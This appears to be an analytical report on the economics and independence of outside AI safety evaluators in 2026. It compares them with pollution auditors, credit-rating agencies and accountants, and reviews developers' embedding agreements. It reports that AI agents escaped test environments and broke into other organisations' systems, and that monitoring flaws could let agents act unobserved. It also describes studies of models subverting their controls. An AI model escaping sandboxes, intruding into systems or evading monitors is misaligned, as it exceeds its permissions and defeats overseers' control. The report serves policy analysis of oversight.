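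### Why so much money arrived in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to help investigate, and METR did so without payment. The incident quickly raised demand for outside evaluators. In October, CNBC wrote that they had been in "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier.

But the incident can't have prompted all the funding. METR announced its $71 million on 14 August and had raised it over the previous six months, about five of which came before the break-in. Investors in Vals AI gave commercial reasons for investing, and the company's sales had been growing all year. The incident is a more plausible cause of the Accenture contract in September. According to CNBC, Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators came from an essay by Amodei, which followed the departure of researchers who had warned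 publicly about the dangers of AI.

Law is another possible cause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside evaluation now appears in the code of practice under the EU's AI law and in SB 315, the Illinois law that requires annual audits. Investors and donors who expect demand for auditors to surge have a reason to fund auditor training and test methods before the rules take effect.

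Market structure is a weaker explanation for the timing. Frontier training was already limited to a few companies in 2024, when METR received $13.6 million. Industry growth could have made a difference even if concentration stayed the same. If the industry in the earlier illustration doubles in size and testing still costs 20, a firm with 15 per cent of the benefit gains 30 instead of 15, so it would pay for all the testing.

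Concentration is more convincing as an explanation for the size of the Accenture contract. The events of the summer may have alarmed many developers, but a company with $50 million in annual sales couldn't have responded by promising $200 million a year.

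## What other industries show about auditors paid by those they audit

Outside evaluation of AI is too new to show whether developers get more favorable results from examiners they pay, but other industries have used this arrangement for decades. Companies hire the auditors who check their accounts, food safety and carbon offsets, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed such examiners' incentives, so they tested such a reform in an experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

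### Few clients or few auditors

One would expect auditors to be more lenient when there are few clients, because an auditor with few clients can't easily afford to lose one. Having few auditors should make them stricter, because an unhappy client has fewer alternatives and each auditor earns profits that it could lose in a scandal.

Most studies compare markets with more or fewer auditors. The dispute over large AI companies is mainly about clients, so these studies are only indirectly relevant to it.

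| Market | Clients | Examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | hundreds of plants | about 40 firms |
| Car emissions tests in the United States | millions of drivers | more than 11,000 facilities |
| Corporate bond ratings | more than a thousand companies | two large agencies, later three |
| Ratings of subprime mortgage securities | 12 arrangers with 80 per cent of the business | three large agencies |
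| Audits of listed American companies | thousands of companies | five large firms, later four |
| Evaluations of frontier AI | a few developers | a few evaluators |

The market for rating mortgage securities is the closest match to AI in its numbers of clients and examiners. That is discouraging, because many securities with the highest rating collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

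In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants likely to cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. On paper, the scheme had safeguards that limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

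Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

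- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

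Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit. About 29 per cent of the auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

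Under the new system that figure was about 5 per cent, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms joining the new system while dishonest ones stayed out. But the improvement was incomplete, because auditors in the new system still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' readings.

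About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Regulators usually kept their harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so plants slightly over it risked little from an honest report.

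The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which hints that the pay had an effect. But the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whom the plant did not choose still can't do the work for less than it costs, and re-checks alone do little if auditors still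 win business through a reputation for leniency.

This is good evidence that auditors' working terms can change what the same auditors report. There is no obvious reason why AI evaluators would be immune. But the experiment relied on conditions that are mostly missing in AI. Pollution has legal limits and standard measurements, so a second team could repeat a reading to check the first. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, and a second evaluator can check the first only if the developer gives it access to the same version of a secret model.

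Random assignment would also be less effective in a market with only three suitable evaluators, because each would know that it might soon need the same developer's goodwill. Gujarat's pollution control board could close a plant, whereas AI developers still largely decide how to respond to evaluations.

The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment doesn't show that companies would willingly pay for strict audits. When plants paid their own auditors, they paid about half as much as the fund did. They also got lenient reports even though no single plant dominated the market, which weakens the case that a market of many small AI developers would keep examiners honest.

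### Car emissions tests

Most American states that require emissions tests leave them to private firms. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, and most of the harm from a wrong result falls on people who breathe the exhaust. Competition therefore encourages testing facilities to be illegally lenient. The incentive is especially strong where rules restrict price competition, because facilities can still attract drivers with an easier test.

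Each driver provides a tiny part of an inspection facility's income, so pressure from a powerful client can't explain the leniency. Losing one customer makes little difference to a facility, but a reputation for failing cars would hurt its business. Fifty small AI developers could similarly push evaluators towards leniency, even if none were important enough to make a threat.

The study didn't randomly add competitors, so other differences between local markets might explain part of the association it found. Drivers also have less reason than AI developers to want a strict examiner, because few people ask drivers which examiner tested their car.

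Frontier developers now have few qualified evaluators to choose from, so it is harder for them to find a lenient one than it is for drivers. That could change as new firms enter the market to carry out the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. More auditors would ease the shortage of skilled staff but would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one.

### A third credit-rating agency

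Investors used to pay for credit ratings. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying spread, rating agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt instead. Investors who bought a rating could easily pass it on, and the agencies could do little to stop them. AI evaluators who relied on selling their reports to users would have the same problem.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings for decades, and many politicians and regulators wanted more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, expanded its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could compare the older agencies' ratings in industries where Fitch had a large share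 with those where it had a small one.

Ratings from Moody's and S&P were more generous where Fitch had a larger market share. A rise of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for companies' finances and other lasting differences between them. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

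The ratings also became less informative. By their estimates, when Fitch issued about 13 per cent of an industry's ratings, companies that S&P classed as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it classed as safer. When Fitch issued about 31 per cent, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The link between a bond's rating and its yield weakened by about a third between the same two levels of competition.

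Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. A rating agency that expects large profits for years has a reason to protect its reputation, but if it expects rivals to take much of that business anyway, it has less to lose by pleasing a client today. Keeley makes a similar argument about bank charters.

Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so whatever drew it to an industry might also have raised ratings there. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming or more profitable industries, or where companies' accounts were worse at predicting default. But Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) with further controls for differences between industries, and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings.

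Evidence from other kinds of ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that had previously had one agency. So a monopoly isn't always best, even if a third or fourth agency sometimes does harm.

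Share analysts are another exception. Competition seems to improve their work, perhaps because the investors who use their recommendations pay for them indirectly, and because their short-term forecasts are soon proved right or wrong. A credit rating, by contrast, may take ten or twenty years to test, since many companies first get one long before the bond is due. The default tests included only 186 defaults among thousands of companies.

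Feedback on AI evaluations may be slower still. If an evaluator says that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, years without an attack are weak evidence that it was right, because there may have been no attempt. Limiting the number of evaluators might preserve the profits that reward a good reputation, but reputation is a weak safeguard if nobody can tell which evaluators deserve a good one.

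### How a second examiner can make things worse

If the client decides which results to publish, competition among examiners can do harm even when all of them are honest. Issuers of complex securities have often been able to ask an agency for a rating, see it, and pay only if they wanted it published. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled how shopping for ratings in this way affects investors.

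In their model, half of all investments are good and half are bad, and each agency receives a private signal about which kind it is looking at. Suppose, as an illustration, that the signal is right 80 per cent of the time and that agencies always report it honestly. With one agency, a bad investment has a 20 per cent chance of getting a good rating. With two independent agencies, the chance that at least one gives it a good rating is

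1 − 0.8² = 0.36

or 36 per cent. If the issuer hides bad ratings, a second honest agency nearly doubles the chance that a bad investment reaches the market with a good rating attached.

Careful investors can correct for this. If they know that the issuer consulted two agencies but see only one good rating, they can infer that the other was bad. Two equally reliable ratings that conflict cancel out, so the investment has a 50 per cent chance of being bad. An investor who takes the single good rating at face value would put that chance at 20 per cent. If both ratings were good, it would be about 6 per cent.

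A second agency therefore gives careful investors more information but exposes trusting investors to more deception. In many of the cases Bolton and colleagues examined, investors and issuers together did worse with two agencies than with one. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation depends on its future business, one agency was always better.

The arithmetic is almost the same as in the earlier example of fifty people testing an open-weight model, but the conclusion is the opposite. Each extra tester makes the public more likely to hear about a flaw if testers can publish without the developer's permission. If the developer decides what to publish, adding testers instead increases the chance that it will have a good report to show.

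Agencies in the model can also lie. An agency that receives a bad signal earns nothing by reporting it, because the issuer won't buy the rating. It can instead inflate the rating and collect the fee, but it risks losing future business if the investment fails. The invented figures below show how the choice might change.

| Situation | Fee from inflating the rating | Expected loss of future business | Choice |
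|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, ordinary client | 10 | 20 per cent of 100 = 20 | honest rating |
| One agency, client with three times the fees | 30 | 20 per cent of 100 = 20 | inflated rating |
| One agency, ordinary client, boom | 10 | 5 per cent of 100 = 5 | inflated rating |
| One of two agencies, ordinary client | 10 | 20 per cent of 40 = 8 | inflated rating |

The second row shows the effect of concentration among clients, and the fourth shows the effect of competition among agencies. An industry with many examiners and one dominant client would suffer from both. The third row is a warning for a fast-growing industry, because examiners risk less by writing a lenient report while failures are rare.

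Bolton and colleagues cite some evidence that large clients affect ratings. In a sample of subprime mortgage securities, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the business. Separate research found that agencies gave large issuers of complex securities more favourable ratings, and that repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had rated them generously early on. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

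Shopping for a favorable rating depends on the issuer's ability to keep information from the agencies. Such shopping matters less for ordinary corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of those sold publicly in the United States from the companies' public accounts, whether or not the issuer pays. The issuer of a complex mortgage security could prevent a rating by withholding the information an agency needed. A closed AI developer can block an audit in much the same way.

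Simply shopping for the best result is harder with AI evaluations than with credit ratings. A rating is a single grade on a familiar scale, so an issuer can easily compare offers. An evaluation may run to hundreds of pages about several dangers, and two evaluators may not have tested for the same things. But the lack of a common scale also makes a lenient evaluation harder to recognise, and a developer can commission narrow tests instead of asking for a better grade.

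In Bolton and colleagues' model, making issuers pay before they see a rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it, though issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. The researchers would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating an issuer requests. They add that an agency guaranteed its fee may put less effort into accuracy, so someone may need to check its methods.

### Accounting firms and their largest clients

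The strongest evidence against critics of client-pays arrangements comes from accounting. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2001) examined whether local offices of the then five largest accounting firms favoured their most important clients. It compared clients within the same office because losing one may be disastrous for that office even if it barely affects the whole firm.

Reynolds and Francis looked at how much freedom auditors gave companies in the accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better, and at how readily auditors warned that a company might not survive. They found no sign that audit offices favoured large clients. If anything, the offices were stricter with them. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which are greater when a large client fails, outweighed their wish to keep the fees.

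Later work suggests that whether auditors are more lenient with important clients depends on the surrounding law. In a 2009 study of American audit offices, Li found no link in 2001 between a client's importance and the chance that auditors would warn it might not survive. In 2003, after Congress had tightened the rules, auditors were more likely to issue such warnings about important clients. Chen, Sun and Wu reported in 2010 that individual auditors in China were less likely to criticise the accounts of their most important clients between 1995 and 2000, but not from 2001 to 2004, when legal and regulatory pressure on auditors was stronger.

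These studies are less direct than the Gujarat experiment. Nobody re-measured the companies' true profits, so the researchers had to infer leniency from unusual estimates and missing warnings. A large client may also have better accounts, or more skill at hiding bad ones. Even so, the studies give good reason to doubt that an auditor will always be lenient with its biggest client.

The best-known example on the other side is Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, an American energy company. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. The following year Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits and went bankrupt. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, and the firm collapsed in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later, when little of the firm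 remained.

Critics can attribute Andersen's failure to challenge Enron to the fees it earned, although Enron provided less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Protecting that income made no sense for a firm that stood to lose everything, but the people in charge of the account may have seen it differently, since their careers depended on keeping the client. One scandal can't show how often auditors give in to such pressure, because it leaves out the times when they resisted.

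Andersen's fall also reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. Concentration among auditors may make their reputations more valuable, but it also makes a threat to destroy a firm less believable, because large companies would then have even fewer auditors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated audit markets can give auditors better incentives to work honestly, but think recent American history shows that, without regulators, even very concentrated markets can't keep reporting reliable.

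The reassuring results from accounting only partly apply to AI. Accountants check companies against detailed rules, and investors who lose money can sue them for missing a breach. AI evaluators have few agreed rules to apply, and a court would have trouble deciding whether a competent evaluator should have caught a particular danger. Without a realistic threat of punishment for leniency, evaluators are likely to be influenced more by a large client's fees than accountants are.

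The focus on local offices is useful for AI too. Accenture as a whole could probably lose Anthropic's $200 million a year without much difficulty, but the staff who evaluate Claude may have no other client of that size, and their jobs could depend on whether Anthropic renews the contract.

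## The terms on which AI companies admitted outside evaluators in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies in the second half of 2026. Their terms are the most direct evidence so far of how much control a large AI company keeps over the oversight it invites.

OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators before either company had publicly promised to. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By then the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the two nonprofits also helped to investigate that. Reuters reported that the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the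 last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that there was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Anthropic's models had also escaped from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 12 September Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. Altman made a similar promise the same day and spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator later that month and announced in October that it had admitted six METR employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.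 Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates models, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings.

### What each agreement allows

The developer chose the evaluator in every case.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Scope | Access to staff and records | Publication and redaction | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | Like an employee's, as announced; details unsettled | Anthropic approves reports by new evaluators | Joint business group; large customer |
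| METR, chosen by Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories | Free use of models |
| Apollo, chosen by OpenAI | Not reported; Apollo usually charges a market rate | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or controls | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Earlier joint research |
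| METR, chosen by OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; OpenAI's monitoring | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI redacts confidential information first | Free use of models |
| Transluce, chosen by OpenAI | Not reported | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | OpenAI redacts confidential information first | Not reported |
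| Goodfire, chosen by OpenAI | Not reported | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

METR got its best terms from Anthropic. According to Clubic, Anthropic gave the six METR employees desks and company hardware, and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because they may also work for its rivals, but says it will generally try to share it when a serious question depends on it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can complain publicly about a redaction without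 revealing what was removed.

Accenture has weaker rights, even though it is the evaluator Anthropic has said it will pay. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, and those at the highest also have employee-like access. So far only METR has reached the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than it had promised embedded evaluators a month earlier.

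A trial period makes sense for a company sharing confidential information with outsiders. But during the trial, the company must approve anything the evaluator publishes, and it later decides whether to promote the evaluator, which gives the evaluator an obvious reason to avoid displeasing it.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is the most detailed of its four such agreements. A team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because it cannot technically provide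 it, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo also can't freely publish what those employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but without revealing what the engineer had said.

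METR can decide for itself what to investigate at OpenAI, but only within a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such a refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the prospect of a later purchase would give OpenAI another way to influence it.

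### Who controls what evaluators publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies then privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. As recently as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

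Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

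The agreements that have since become public are consistent with Anthropic's reply. METR, which had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, got the right to publish, while newer partners need approval to publish. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with the monitoring review that summer. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to CNA. They said they expected more transparency in future, and Apollo's agreement in November provided it.

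Trade secrets make outside evaluation difficult because details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to a competitor and may also explain why the model misbehaves. A person with knowledge of dealings between evaluators and companies told Reuters that the two sides have argued over such information before. A promise to redact only confidential information is therefore weak if the company decides what counts as confidential. Anthropic's list of narrow categories gives METR a standard to cite, at least in public, if it disputes a redaction.

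OpenAI may also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to competitors. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evidence in an evaluator's report could help the state's case.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

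Embedded evaluators need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduced a post in which Korbak said he believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings that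 OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement carried in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what their open letter described. It also said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

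OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but METR was among the four evaluators it chose in November. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because employees can't easily tell which conversations the company would regard as leaks. Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the team, Apollo has to tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Someone with a complaint about OpenAI would probably not come forward on those terms.

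### The agreements against the evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators set out what they wanted before most of these agreements existed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, lists five conditions covering independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. It was published with more than 100 signatures and later passed 200. The signatories include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity.

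Accenture falls short on independence. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. They don't object to a developer paying for an evaluation, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Apollo Research follows the same principle, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, but refuses fees that depend on the result and separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company.

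Both developers come closer to meeting the condition of having several evaluators with different expertise. OpenAI has four, while Anthropic has three and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's involvement could raise the question of independence again, because its buyer, Nvidia, was expected to buy shares in Anthropic.

The signatories accept redactions only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time. METR's terms at Anthropic are fairly close to this. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are weaker because the company can withhold the evidence behind a conclusion, though it can't stop Apollo from publishing the conclusion. The signatories also want evaluators to have direct access to a company's board, which matters when a report is critical of the managers who receive it.

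Protection from retaliation depends heavily on funding. The signatories ask for funding that continues even if the findings embarrass the developer. METR has such funding at both companies because its money comes from elsewhere. Anthropic and Accenture have announced nothing that would protect Accenture's contract in the same way.

OpenAI falls furthest short on access. The letter's standard is the access that the company's own highly privileged staff have for comparable work, including private conversations with colleagues. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards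 exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are good choices and welcomes OpenAI's voluntary step, but he agrees that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

Apollo Research accepted considerably less access at OpenAI than it had called for seven weeks earlier, and described the arrangement as a pilot. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which Apollo published on 29 September, argued that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that evaluators needed "employee-equivalent access". Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the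 developer and report the results publicly. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows that design and will test four claims, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

The principles also warn that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings do not affect a company's decisions. To guard against this, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. A four-month project with two reports falls well short of continuous assessment, and neither developer has promised to delay or change a model in response to an evaluator's findings.

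### Whether METR is independent

METR says it refuses payment from AI companies and their employees. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a disclosure in which METR admitted that free use of the companies' models and access to unreleased ones give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR's team embedded at Anthropic does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

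Critics don't think refusing payment is enough. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because it and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the organisations behind the Forum's letter more broadly, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which then fund the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for example, previously advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors of BP and Shell.

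Bak-Coleman takes his test from METR's policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less, and he thinks many outsiders would. His evidence is a map of connections, which can't show that anyone softened a finding, and he says his point is about the structure and how the public perceives it rather than about individuals. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR in reply that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies.

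METR's published criticisms of OpenAI are evidence that it doesn't simply protect developers. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that METR shares its donors' beliefs about AI, because an evaluator whose supporters worry about losing control of AI may be more inclined to report alarming findings than reassuring ones. Still, Bak-Coleman's doubts about METR are a poor reason to prefer an evaluator that the developer pays and can more easily punish.

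### What changes when there are few developers

Losing access can worry an evaluator as much as losing a fee. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the Hugging Face investigation, but METR and Redwood said, according to Reuters, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is the best evidence so far that developers can influence a report without paying for it.

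Concentration makes the problem worse because an evaluator that loses one frontier developer has few others to turn to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, for example, agreed to five for its test of OpenAI's Astra model and got four, so it tested less than it had planned.

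To prevent leaks, the companies discussed in the negotiations whether to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which could increase this dependence. If the bar covered whole organisations and not just individuals, an evaluator with access to Anthropic and OpenAI would have to give up one of them. It would then depend entirely on the other, and no evaluator would be inside both companies to compare how they handled the same danger. METR's work with both suggests that no such rule now applies to whole organisations. Accenture will also work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture from evaluators that work with rivals.

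Concentration also has advantages here. METR has about 35 employees, so even if all of them did this work, it could embed six-person teams at five developers at most, and could not cover an industry of fifty. When two companies lead an industry, each also notices what the other promises. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within a day, though OpenAI did not later match the terms that Anthropic gave METR.

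### What evaluators have found so far

The summer's monitoring review produced the clearest change in a developer's behaviour. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have let agents take many actions unobserved. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators told CNA they had not checked the fixes.

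The Hugging Face report made the scale of that incident public, but it didn't prompt OpenAI's July pause in training, which began before the investigators reported.

Evaluators have published less about Anthropic. SecureBio released a pilot review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but not whether the model was well aligned. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR is also investigating the cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems.

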